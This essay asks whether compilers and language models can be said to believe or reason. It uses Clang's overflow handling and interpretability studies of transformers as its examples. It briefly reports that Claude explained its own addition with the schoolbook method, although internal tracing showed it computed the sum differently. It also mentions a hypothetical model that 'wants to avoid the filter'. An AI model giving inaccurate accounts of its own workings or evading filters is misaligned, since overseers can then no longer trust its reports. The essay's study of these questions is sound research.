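McCarthy argues that it can help to describe a program as having beliefs even when you can read its code. You usually can't observe what state the program is in at a given moment, and simulating it along with its surroundings could be a billion times too slow. A statement about its beliefs may also cover more cases than any finite number of simulations. His example is a time-sharing system, the software that let many users share one computer. If it refuses to run your program, perhaps it "believes" that you have used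 up your quota, or that your program needs something that isn't available. An engineer can test these guesses while knowing little about the code.

Even a thermostat can have beliefs on this account, but only that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. McCarthy admits that ascribing these beliefs is of little use to anyone studying thermostats, and that he does it partly to provoke people. But he limits the beliefs we can ascribe. A machine's beliefs should include the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, be reasonably consistent, and change sensibly when new information arrives. Its behaviour should look fairly rational given those beliefs, and we should ascribe no more of them than the behaviour requires, so a stone, which does nothing, has none.

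The AI researcher Allen Newell made the idea part of computer engineering in "The Knowledge Level" (1982). Engineers already describe the same computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic gates or a running program. Newell added a level above the program that describes only what the system knows, its goals and the actions it can take. The main law at this level is that if a system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. A route planner that knows a bridge is closed will send you another way, whether it stores the roads as a table or as a network. But the description is often incomplete. If two routes are equally good, you can't tell from the planner's knowledge and goals which one it will pick.

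### The missing overflow check

Here is a C function whose author was trying to be careful:

```c
int next(int n) {
    if (n + 1 < n)
        return -1;
    return n + 1;
}
```

The function should return −1 if `n` is already the largest possible integer. Its author expects `n + 1` to wrap round to a negative number, which would make the test true. But with optimisation on, Clang deletes the test and always returns `n + 1`. C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler only has to preserve the function's behaviour in runs without overflow, and in those the test is always false. Programmers explain this by saying the compiler "assumes" signed overflow never happens. GCC has also had an optional warning that began "assuming signed overflow does not occur".

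The word "assumes" can help you predict things about the compiler that a description of its design wouldn't, depending on the description. Suppose the description is a list of rewriting rules, one of which replaces `n + 1 < n` with "false". That rule covers only one pattern. Someone who has heard only that the compiler assumes no overflow can correctly guess that it will also simplify `x * 2 / 2` to `x`, and that the check in `next` will survive if `n` is an unsigned integer, because C defines what happens when an unsigned integer gets too big.

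But a better description of the design covers all these cases just as well without mentioning belief. Clang's developers built it to look for faster code that behaves the same as the original whenever no signed overflow occurs.

"Assumes" can also lead you astray. Consider a second version of the function, where `INT_MAX` is the largest possible integer:

```c
int next2(int n) {
    int m = n + 1;
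    if (n == INT_MAX)
        return -1;
    return m;
}
```

Someone who was sure that `n + 1` never overflows would conclude that `n` can't be `INT_MAX` and would delete this test as well, but Clang keeps it. In LLVM's intermediate representation, such an addition produces a "poison" value if it overflows, which has no effect unless something uses it. Nothing uses it here, because the function returns −1 instead.

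A person's assumptions also respond to evidence. A colleague who assumed that overflow never happens would probably reconsider on seeing that the programmer had tested for it in `next`, whereas Clang deletes the test.

So the supposed belief does poorly on McCarthy's criteria, because it lacks an obvious consequence and doesn't change when it should. "The compiler assumes that signed overflow never happens" is shorthand for a fact about the compiler's design, and programmers who take it more literally will sometimes predict the wrong machine code.

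### Dijkstra's objection

Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to stop using intentional descriptions altogether. In *The fruits of misunderstanding*, Dijkstra (1983) objects to talk of programs "trying to do things" and "knowing things". He argues that this habit is harmful because it invites programmers to identify with the program as it runs, and so to follow it step by step through one run after another, when there are far too many possible runs to follow. He wanted them to reason about the program's text instead, temporarily ignoring that a computer can execute it.

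The programmer who wrote `next` made roughly the mistake that Dijkstra had in mind, by imagining a run in which `n + 1` wraps round. Comparing the function's text with the rules of C would have shown that the test can't be true in any case that C defines. The word "assumes" didn't cause this mistake, and it helps to correct it. "The compiler assumes that overflow never happens" applies to every run, so it gives the programmer a reason not to rely on the one they imagined.

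Dijkstra (1985), in *On anthropomorphism in science*, adds that when we describe a thing as if it were a person, we can't control which human connotations the description carries. `next2` is an example. People who assume something usually draw conclusions from it, but Clang didn't draw this one.

Programmers still talk about computers as if they were people, despite Dijkstra's criticism. Wheeler (2013) points out that many good programmers do this even though they know that computers follow rules mindlessly. Apparently they can use this language to make quick predictions without being fooled by it.

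### A formal test for agents

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). A *device* hypothesis describes a system by a mapping from inputs to outputs. An *agent* hypothesis describes it by a goal, and predicts that it will do whatever best achieves the goal. If $h$ is the behaviour you have observed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid h)}{P(\text{device} \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{agent})}{P(h \mid \text{device})} \times \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}.$$

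The last fraction is the odds you gave before seeing anything, and the one before it compares how well the two kinds of hypothesis predicted what you saw. In the full version, $P(h \mid \text{agent})$ averages over many possible goals and $P(h \mid \text{device})$ over many possible mappings, with weights chosen in advance. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on objects moving around a simple grid.

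Here is a simplified calculation with made-up numbers. You give a compiler ten unfamiliar programs, each containing a test that matters only if signed overflow happens. It deletes eight of the tests and keeps two. On the agent hypothesis, the compiler believes that overflow never happens and wants fast code, so you expect it to delete each test with probability 0.9. On the device hypothesis, it applies a fixed list of rules that you haven't seen, so you give each deletion a probability of 0.5. Then

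$$P(h \mid \text{agent}) = 0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0043,$$

$$P(h \mid \text{device}) = 0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098.$$

If you started with even odds, the odds are now about 4.4 to 1 in favour of the agent, a probability of about 82%.

Now suppose you had already read the compiler's source code and could predict each of the ten results with probability 0.99. The device hypothesis then scores $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, and the odds are about 210 to 1 in favour of the device. The compiler did the same thing in both cases, so the calculation measures which description works better for a particular observer. Whether the compiler reasons presumably does not depend on whether someone has read its source code.

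Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a criterion in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that depends less on the observer's knowledge. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, where the trained network usually won't adapt by itself but the training process would have produced a different network.

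The conclusion about the thermostat also applies to Clang. If a new C standard made signed overflow wrap around, existing copies of Clang would keep deleting the check in `next`, and Clang's developers would write a new version.

Language models are harder to classify because they can adapt to some changes without further training. If you tell a good model that it is working in a dialect of C where overflow wraps around, it can keep the overflow check. Clang can do this too, but only because its developers foresaw the need and added the `-fwrapv` setting, whereas a model can often handle a dialect you have just invented.

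### Do language models have stable beliefs?

A model might adapt to your dialect in one conversation and ignore the same instructions, slightly reworded, in the next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They argue that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models' behaviour is organised enough for goals to explain it. For a follower of Dennett, having beliefs and desires depends on that.

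Some of their evidence comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, both get nothing. In an experiment by Mei and colleagues, an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the other role. That is suggestive, but coding agents provide much better evidence. These are language models that can use files and other software to work on a task over many steps. An agent may write out a plan, follow it, run tests, and change the plan when a test fails. It would be very hard to predict the agent's next step without mentioning the plan.

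Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. Users set the agent's goals, each session starts from a blank slate, and training may have produced a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The point about users seems weak to me. If your boss asks you to book a flight, you didn't choose the goal, but you may still have to reason about how to achieve it. The blank slate is also less of a problem than it was, since many products now keep notes between sessions. The patchwork is more worrying, because a system with enough competing tendencies can do almost anything, and ascribing goals to it then does little to help us predict its behavior.

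Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess with you on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in the poem you asked for on Monday. This is plausible as long as the model is stable within a conversation. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, and the model sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. That could be true, but it needs careful testing, because if any output that conflicts with the hypothesis can be called a lie, no output can count as evidence against it.

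Stability isn't enough for belief either. A compiler is much more stable than any language model, but it has far less behaviour that beliefs and desires would help explain.

It is also unclear how anyone could measure the strength of a model's beliefs. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that all the main methods are unreliable. You can ask the model how confident it is, but random sampling affects the number it gives. You can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the result depends on the temperature setting. You can look up the probability that the model assigns to the token "Paris", but that is the probability of a word, and a model certain of the answer might begin its reply with "The".

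### Taking the descriptions literally

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can attribute beliefs and intentions to language models without settling any of this first. As Millière and Buckner describe it, their argument starts from our everyday ability to recognise when someone has answered a question. By the same standards, language models answer questions all the time. Answering only makes sense as the act of a creature with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a model answered a question also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever mean this literally, unlike those who treat a model's beliefs as a useful fiction.

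Compilers are a problem for this argument. Programmers say just as readily that a compiler complained about line 12, refused to build the program or assumed something about overflow. Complaining also seems to presuppose beliefs, so by the same reasoning Clang would have beliefs too.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that descriptions of a compiler don't fit together the way descriptions of a person do. We say that Clang complains about line 12, but nobody adds that it hopes you will fix the line, or that it would withdraw the complaint if you explained yourself. And `next2` showed that Clang can "assume" something without concluding what follows. You can question a language model for much longer, asking why it objects to line 12, describing a dialect of C where the line would be fine, and checking whether its answers fit together. They often do. This makes a literal reading more plausible for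 models than for compilers, although Block's lookup machine would also pass this test within its one-hour limit.

### Is belief too cheap?

Dennett's critics object that if a thing has beliefs whenever it is useful to say so, almost anything has beliefs. Dijkstra makes a similar point by mocking ancient Greek physics, in which stones fell because they wanted to be at the centre of the earth, and heavier stones were heavier because they wanted it more. When Galileo found that heavier stones don't fall faster, one could keep the explanation by adding that they are also lazier.

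Dennett replies that the description is justified only if it gives you predictions that you couldn't easily get otherwise. In one of his examples, a lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. You can predict from this that the lectern won't move, but you knew that already. Describing the stones as lazy fails for a related reason, since whoever did so already knew the result. The formal test also penalises this, because it assigns weight to goals in advance, and a goal tailored to the data afterwards can have only a little of that weight.

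This rules out attributing beliefs to stones and lecterns, but not to thermostats. Dennett accepts that, and holds that we differ from thermostats in degree. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is stricter. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and "it wants food" captures what these episodes have in common, which a physiological description probably wouldn't. In a thermostat, the same simple mechanism produces every episode, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't reveal anything in common that a description of the mechanism would miss. By this standard, Clang's treatment of overflow is closer to the thermostat, because one sentence about Clang's design covers it. A language model that can explain the overflow bug in English, in French and by writing a Python test looks more like the animal.

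Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, favour denying that human thoughts have some special, built-in meaning that machines lack. They discuss an example that seems to support the opposing view, that a machine's beliefs are only a manner of speaking while ours are real. An American vending machine goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. If it is moved to Panama, where a coin made from the same stock is legal tender, the same state registers a Panamanian coin, and an American quarter counts as a fake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, which suggests that its state never really meant anything and that only its users' purposes did. Dennett and Haugeland call this theme persuasive but "not really an argument". Their denial that human thoughts are special in this way is a large part of Dennett's theory, and people who can't accept it will go on thinking that he attributes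 beliefs too readily.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises a more practical worry in the discussion under jbkjr's post: the intentional stance may have worked in every situation so far without giving us reason to expect it to work in a new one. To expect that, we need to know something about the mechanism or have other evidence about how the system generalises. Another commenter mentions a metal ball that seems to pursue a goal because a magnet controls it. If a person is moving the magnet, the intentional stance will predict the ball very well, but only until that person stops moving it.

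### Belief without reasoning, responsibility or consciousness

A machine may have beliefs in Dennett's sense and still not reason. McCarthy, who attributed three beliefs to the thermostat, noted that it does no reasoning with them. Newell designed the knowledge level to leave out how a system gets from what it knows to what it does. For example, if you suppose that a calculator knows arithmetic, you can predict that it will show 40 for 5 × 8, even if it looks the answer up in a table. So the intentional stance could justify attributing to a machine the beliefs that reasoning requires, but it can't show whether the machine inferred one belief from another.

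Whether a machine is responsible for its actions is a separate question. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, an essay on a discussion forum, observes that until recently anything that could give reasons for its actions could also be held responsible for them, so nobody needed to distinguish the two. The description "the model wants to avoid the filter" may correctly predict what a model will do without showing that the model can be held responsible for it. A commenter adds that a model can't make amends or pay a penalty. The essay assumes that models reason, which is disputed, but its distinction holds whether or not they do. The child who works out from a bicycle that a friend isn't behind the tree is reasoning, but a court would hold that child responsible for very little.

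People who attribute beliefs to a machine also easily come to attribute consciousness to it. Millière and Buckner cite a survey published in 2024 in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and more frequent users tended to attribute more. They see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, partly because the models lack features that leading theories require, such as certain kinds of feedback loop. Whether a model is conscious does not affect how well we can predict what it will write by describing it as having beliefs.

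We already attribute beliefs to some things without supposing that they feel anything. Analysts might predict that an airline will buy fuel in advance because it believes prices are about to rise and wants to keep its costs down. A court can fine the airline if it breaks the law. Yet hardly anyone thinks the airline itself, as opposed to the people who work there, is conscious.

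## Internal computation: general procedures and memorised patterns in language models

On most accounts of inference, whether a language model infers anything depends on how it computes its answers. It might use a procedure that works for any subject, a huge store of memorised patterns, or both. Programmers can read a compiler's rules in its source code, but researchers have to work out a language model's rules, if it has any, by experimenting on the network.

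In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared reverse-engineering a neural network to turning a program's machine code back into readable source code, a comparison quoted by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Networks are harder in one respect, because they have no equivalent of the processor manual that explains each machine-code instruction. Researchers first have to find out which of the numbers inside a network work together.

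### Programs compiled into transformers

Some compilers produce the weights of a transformer instead of machine code. They began with RASP, a small programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021. Its operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. This RASP program reverses a word:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
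result   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

`indices` numbers the letters from 0, so for "cat" it is 0, 1, 2, and `opposite` is 2, 1, 0. `select` pairs each position with the position whose number matches, so the first is paired with the last. `aggregate` then copies the letter from the paired position, which gives "tac". Together, `select` and `aggregate` do the work of attention. (RASP lets every position look at every other. Most language models can only look backwards, so they would need a slightly different program.)

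In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. They compiled programs that sort lists, count tokens and check whether brackets match. The resulting networks run these programs on inputs up to a fixed length, without training.

A transformer can follow an exact rule, and knowing that a system is a transformer doesn't settle whether it reasons. If a sorting program in C doesn't reason, a transformer that Tracr compiles from a sorting program presumably doesn't either, even though it is the same type of network as the one behind ChatGPT.

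Tracr doesn't show that training would produce such weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output, and it might end with weights that sort most lists but fail on unusual ones.

### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Probes show what information a network's vectors contain, and causal interventions show whether the network uses it. In one kind of intervention, the *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other.

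Suppose a model is given the C function from earlier and correctly answers 40 for `f(5)`. You suspect that it works out `x`, tests whether `x` is greater than 5 and then multiplies `y` by 8. You also think you have found the internal state that holds `x`. To check, you run the model again with `2 * 2` in place of `2 * 3`, and copy that state from the new run into the original one. If you are right, the answer changes to 0, even though the original text still contains `2 * 3`. Copying the state from a run with `3 * 4` should leave the answer at 40, because 12 is also greater than 5. If the model ignored the condition and multiplied `y` by 8, neither copy would change the answer.

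According to Millière and Buckner, part of a network implements an algorithm if its states match the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable would. They add that the match is usually approximate in practice. Sometimes there is no simple algorithm to match, because the network combines many rules of thumb.

### Following variables through a program

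Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on a task that compilers do all the time. Here is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`. To answer it, you have to trace `z` to `q`, `q` to `b`, and `b` to 8, while ignoring `k` and `m`. The real programs had 17 lines and chains of up to four assignments. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, and it trained on 450,000 of these programs.

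The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had found a shortcut, answering with the number on the first line, and a similar one for the second line. These shortcuts often worked because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. After about 14,000 steps, accuracy began to climb again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs the network hadn't seen.

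To see how the trained network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to 5, and ran the network on the altered program. They then copied states from this run into the original run, one place at a time. If a copy changed the network's answer to 5, the state at that place held the number the network used for its answer.

In the example, the place moves along the chain from layer to layer. It starts at the 8. In the middle layers it moves to the `b` in `q = b` and then to the `q` in `z = q`. Near the top it moves to the `z` in the question and finally to the colon, where the network produces its answer. One attention head (a single unit of the attention mechanism) handled both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately.

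Wu and colleagues also found that the vectors have separate parts for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number part had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the name part. In chains of four assignments, they could not trace the number past the second assignment, although the network still answered correctly.

The network kept the first shortcut it learned. When the answer is on the first line, an early layer still sends that number to the final colon without following the chain. The general mechanism overrides this shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. So a system can have a general procedure and still use a shortcut for some of its correct answers.

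The general mechanism is content-independent because it works the same way whichever letters and digits the program contains. Millière and Buckner leave open whether it counts as a bare inferential transition, the basic kind of inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account. The answer depends partly on whether the network's vectors have parts the way sentences do.

This is strong evidence that a trained transformer can do more than match memorised patterns, but much weaker evidence that the network reasons, because LLVM's constant propagation pass does the same job. Anyone who says that the network reasons and LLVM doesn't must point to some other difference, perhaps that the network learned the procedure from examples.

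### A circuit for syllogisms

Wu's network was trained only on toy programs. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million weights that OpenAI trained on ordinary text and released in 2019. They gave it arguments to complete, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, but the model could wrongly repeat B, which followed "All A are" in the first sentence.

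Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and traced which parts of the network responded to the difference. They found a *circuit*, a group of attention heads that together produce the answer:

1. Early heads favour B, because they repeat the first premise.
2. Other heads register that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in the middle of the network makes B less likely.
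4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token.

To check this, they replaced the outputs of chosen heads with averages, which removes the information in them. Performance fell when they did this to the heads in the circuit and stayed intact when they did it to all the others, so the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the task. The circuit also worked when they used numbers in place of letters or wrote "each" instead of "all".

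The circuit is content-independent, but it isn't obviously a rule of logic. It starts with the wrong answer and then corrects it by suppressing the term that occurs twice. Applying this procedure to "All A are B. Some B are C" gives "all A are C", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms of syllogism, and the model reached 60% accuracy on only four of them. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four, none of which contains "no" or "not".

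The next arguments used real words. Some had true premises, such as "all men are humans" and "all humans are mortal". Others had a false premise, such as "all people are blond", paired with "all pilots are people". The circuit was still necessary for both kinds, but sufficient only when the premises were true. When a premise was false, keeping only the circuit didn't restore the model's normal performance.

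Replacing the subject of an argument should make no difference, since the form stays the same. When the arguments used letters, the replacement changed the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 0.35% on average. The average change for arguments that used words was about three times the size of the original preference, although it varied a lot between arguments. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the world interferes with the circuit through other attention heads.

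For these syllogisms, the evidence favours a general procedure with interference, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call misinference, over a tendency just to pick plausible sentences.

### People do this too

In psychology, a *content effect* occurs when the subject matter of a logical problem changes how well people solve it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. People will often accept the argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that all students read, some readers are professors, and therefore some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form.

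Lampinen and colleagues also discuss a puzzle about four cards that show D, F, 3 and 7. You have to decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose 3 instead of 7. In one study, even academic mathematicians got it right less than half the time. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

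Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of these kinds and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, the people and all the models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. On easy problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had little effect on the accuracy of people or models.

People show content effects too, so these effects can't show that models don't reason unless they also show that people don't. They don't show that models reason as people do, either, since similar mistakes can have different causes. Freedom from content effects is also a poor measure of reasoning, because the OCaml compiler has none when it infers types and would therefore count as a better reasoner than a mathematician.

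Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. They asked each model whether syllogisms were valid. One valid example has the premises that all canines are cats and that all canines are dogs, and concludes that some dogs are cats. A 32-billion-weight model called Qwen2.5 got these shares right when it answered without writing out any steps:

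| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

To measure how the model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged its vectors just before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid":

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}.$$

In the later layers, adding this difference to the model's state changed nearly every "invalid" answer to "valid", and subtracting it did the reverse. A second vector, calculated in the same way, represented whether the model judged a sentence to be true. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models studied most closely, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two unrelated distinctions used for comparison scored close to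 0.

The vector for truth could also change the model's answers about validity. To separate truth from validity, the researchers added a vector that captured the difference between judging arguments and judging facts. This cut Qwen2.5's content effect by about four fifths and slightly raised its accuracy. They suspect that models confuse the two because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, but they didn't test this. Writing out steps also greatly reduced the content effect.

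### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to trace how a model answers a particular prompt. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work from 2025, explains the method. The researchers replaced parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with substitutes that do nearly the same calculation using units that are easier to interpret, such as one that is active for Texas. Then they drew a graph of which units affected which.

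For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph went from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and the idea of a capital to Austin. To rule out a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin, the researchers replaced the active units for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the answer must have depended on the intermediate step.

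Language models don't always work out the linking fact when they answer a question that joins two facts. In one study covered by the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), models formed an internal representation of the linking fact when they combined the two facts, but not when they could use a direct association. When the researchers removed the questions with such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

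Other failures come from the fixed number of layers. Early layers have to find the first fact so that later layers can use it to look up the second. If the first fact is found too late, too few layers remain for the second lookup. In some of these cases, researchers got the right answer by copying the late result back into an earlier layer, so that more layers could use it.

A database can also look up Dallas in one table to get Texas, then look up Texas in another to get Austin. The tracing supports the narrower conclusion that the model got to "Austin" through an internal state that stood for Texas. It doesn't show that the model took the fact that Dallas is in Texas to support its answer, as Boghossian's account requires.

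### How Claude adds

Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Later units combined these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The tracing showed no sign of this. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it learned to add by being trained towards correct answers, and nothing in training made its explanation match its actual method.

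A compiler's log of its optimisation passes doesn't have this problem, because programmers put the logging in the code that does the work. People do have it. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. So a false explanation isn't evidence that no reasoning took place, but it does mean you can't find out how Claude adds by asking it.

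Claude's method of addition is partly memorised and partly general. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a model can easily memorise all their sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15. The general part is combining the memorised result with an estimate, which works for many sums the model has never seen. Other models seem to represent numbers in a way that suits this method. The research institute IAIFI describes a study that found numbers arranged along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, in three models. The position along the helix can represent a number's size, while the angle around it represents the last digit. This structure doesn't guarantee correct answers, since one of the three models, GPT-J, got 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

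### A bag of heuristics

Altering Othello-GPT's internal record of the board changed its next move to match the altered board. This does not by itself show that the network had learned the rule of the game, under which you flip a line of your opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of your own.

But the network seems to rely on many local, sometimes conflicting rules, which Millière and Buckner describe as a "bag of heuristics". It adds up the rules' results, and the total is usually right. One hypothetical rule is that a piece in a certain square has probably changed colour if someone has just played two squares to its left.

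The first experiments still show that the network uses its record of the board, but not how it computes that record. To test for a single procedure, you also have to intervene on the steps that produce the record, as Wu and colleagues did for their chains.

Compilers also use collections of local rules. LLVM's pass for combining instructions contains thousands of separate patterns, including one that turns a multiplication by 8 into a shift. But each pattern is supposed to be correct wherever it applies, so LLVM never has to rely on conflicting results adding up to the right answer.

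Wu's network and Othello-GPT are both transformers trained on sequences of symbols, but Wu's network learned a general procedure while Othello-GPT learned a patchwork. The training data may explain part of the difference, since Wu and colleagues designed their programs so that shortcuts would often fail. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which a network first memorised answers and then, much later in training, switched to a general method. The switch came sooner when the data contained more examples of facts combined with other facts. Ordinary text often has too few of these examples, though researchers can add artificial ones. In large models, the switch seems to happen at different times for different subjects, so one model may have a general procedure for one kind of problem and memorised answers for another.

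### Current large models

The clearest results come from the smallest networks. Wu's network had 37.8 million weights, and Kim and colleagues studied models with up to about 1.5 billion. They found similar suppression of the repeated term in the larger versions of GPT-2, but the contributions of individual heads were more complicated. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but it dates from 2024 and much stronger models have replaced it.

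Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms proved hard to produce. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

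In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A tool like this should show "Texas" for the Dallas prompt. Such tools can reveal an intermediate result without showing how the model got it.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic about full explanations. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, argues that researchers wrongly concluded from early experiments that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a preliminary check of a model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neurons had one main job when their positive and negative activity was counted separately, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

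If Cammarata is right, the parts of a network are much easier to name than most researchers thought. Knowing what each neuron responds to helps a great deal, just as sensible variable names help someone reading a program. But you still have to read the program to find out whether it sorts every list or only the common ones.

Such explanations are increasingly needed because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The Dallas prompt was about ten words long, but modern models write thousands of words while working on a hard problem, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* acknowledged in 2025 that its method would have to improve before it could handle text of that length. Explaining how OpenAI's models found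 the auxiliary equation for the local smoothing proof would be a task at least that large.

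## Deliberation: intermediate steps, alternatives and revision

Deliberation is reasoning that considers alternatives, checks them and can revise earlier steps before reaching a conclusion. Modern language models often write thousands of words before they answer, and this text can look very much like deliberation. A model proposes an approach, works through it, writes that something is wrong and tries another.

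Deliberation also matters to people who accept that the OCaml compiler infers but deny that it reasons, because they can say the compiler never deliberates.

### Quick inference and slow inference

People make many inferences without deliberating. In *Logical Thinking*, Johnson-Laird imagines a newspaper report of a signalling fault, followed by the news that "the crash" led to the deaths of ten passengers. Readers conclude at once that the passengers died in the crash. But the report could continue that they survived and were later shot as spies. Johnson-Laird calls quick, unnoticed conclusions like this *implicit* inferences.

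An *explicit* inference takes effort. Suppose Arthur isn't related to Bill, and Bill isn't related to Charles. Is Arthur related to Charles? All three might be unrelated, or Arthur and Charles might be brothers whom Bill has never met. Both possibilities fit the premises, so Arthur may or may not be related to Charles. One or two of the students Johnson-Laird tested said he wasn't. On Johnson-Laird's theory, people making an explicit inference try to construct different situations in which the premises are true, and they make mistakes when they overlook one.

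A compiler can get a similar question right without considering any possibilities. Compilers often need to determine whether two pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) could refer to the same memory. If LLVM has established only that `p` and `q` never do, and that `q` and `r` never do, it reports that `p` and `r` "may alias". That is correct, but LLVM gives the same answer by default whenever it can't establish anything more definite.

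So a correct answer doesn't show that a system deliberated. There are five more specific things to look for:

1. intermediate results that later steps use
2. alternatives that the system represents and compares
3. earlier steps that it revises
4. a decision about when to stop
5. an ability to question the task.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke emphasizes alternatives most. Goedecke argues that turning "A B C D" into "B C D E" by moving each letter forward is only computation, because it leaves no room for going down the wrong track and trying something else. But an algorithm can include wrong tracks, and compilers run several algorithms that do.

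### Search inside a compiler

Compilers produce intermediate results that later steps use. When the compiler translated the C function `f`, each stage worked on the previous stage's output. If an engineer paused the compiler after constant folding and changed the 6 to a 4, the later passes would keep the other branch and `f` would always return 0.

Compilers also compare alternatives and revise earlier decisions when they allocate registers, the few very fast storage slots inside a processor. Values that don't get a register have to go in slower memory. For example, suppose a processor has only two registers, and a function uses `scale` once before a loop and once after it, while the loop uses `i` and `sum` a thousand times. LLVM's standard allocator tends to start with the values that the program needs for longest, so it gives registers to `scale` and `i`. When it gets to `sum`, no register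 is free, so it estimates how much moving each value to memory would slow the program. Moving `scale` would slow it least, so the allocator takes that register back and gives it to `sum`.

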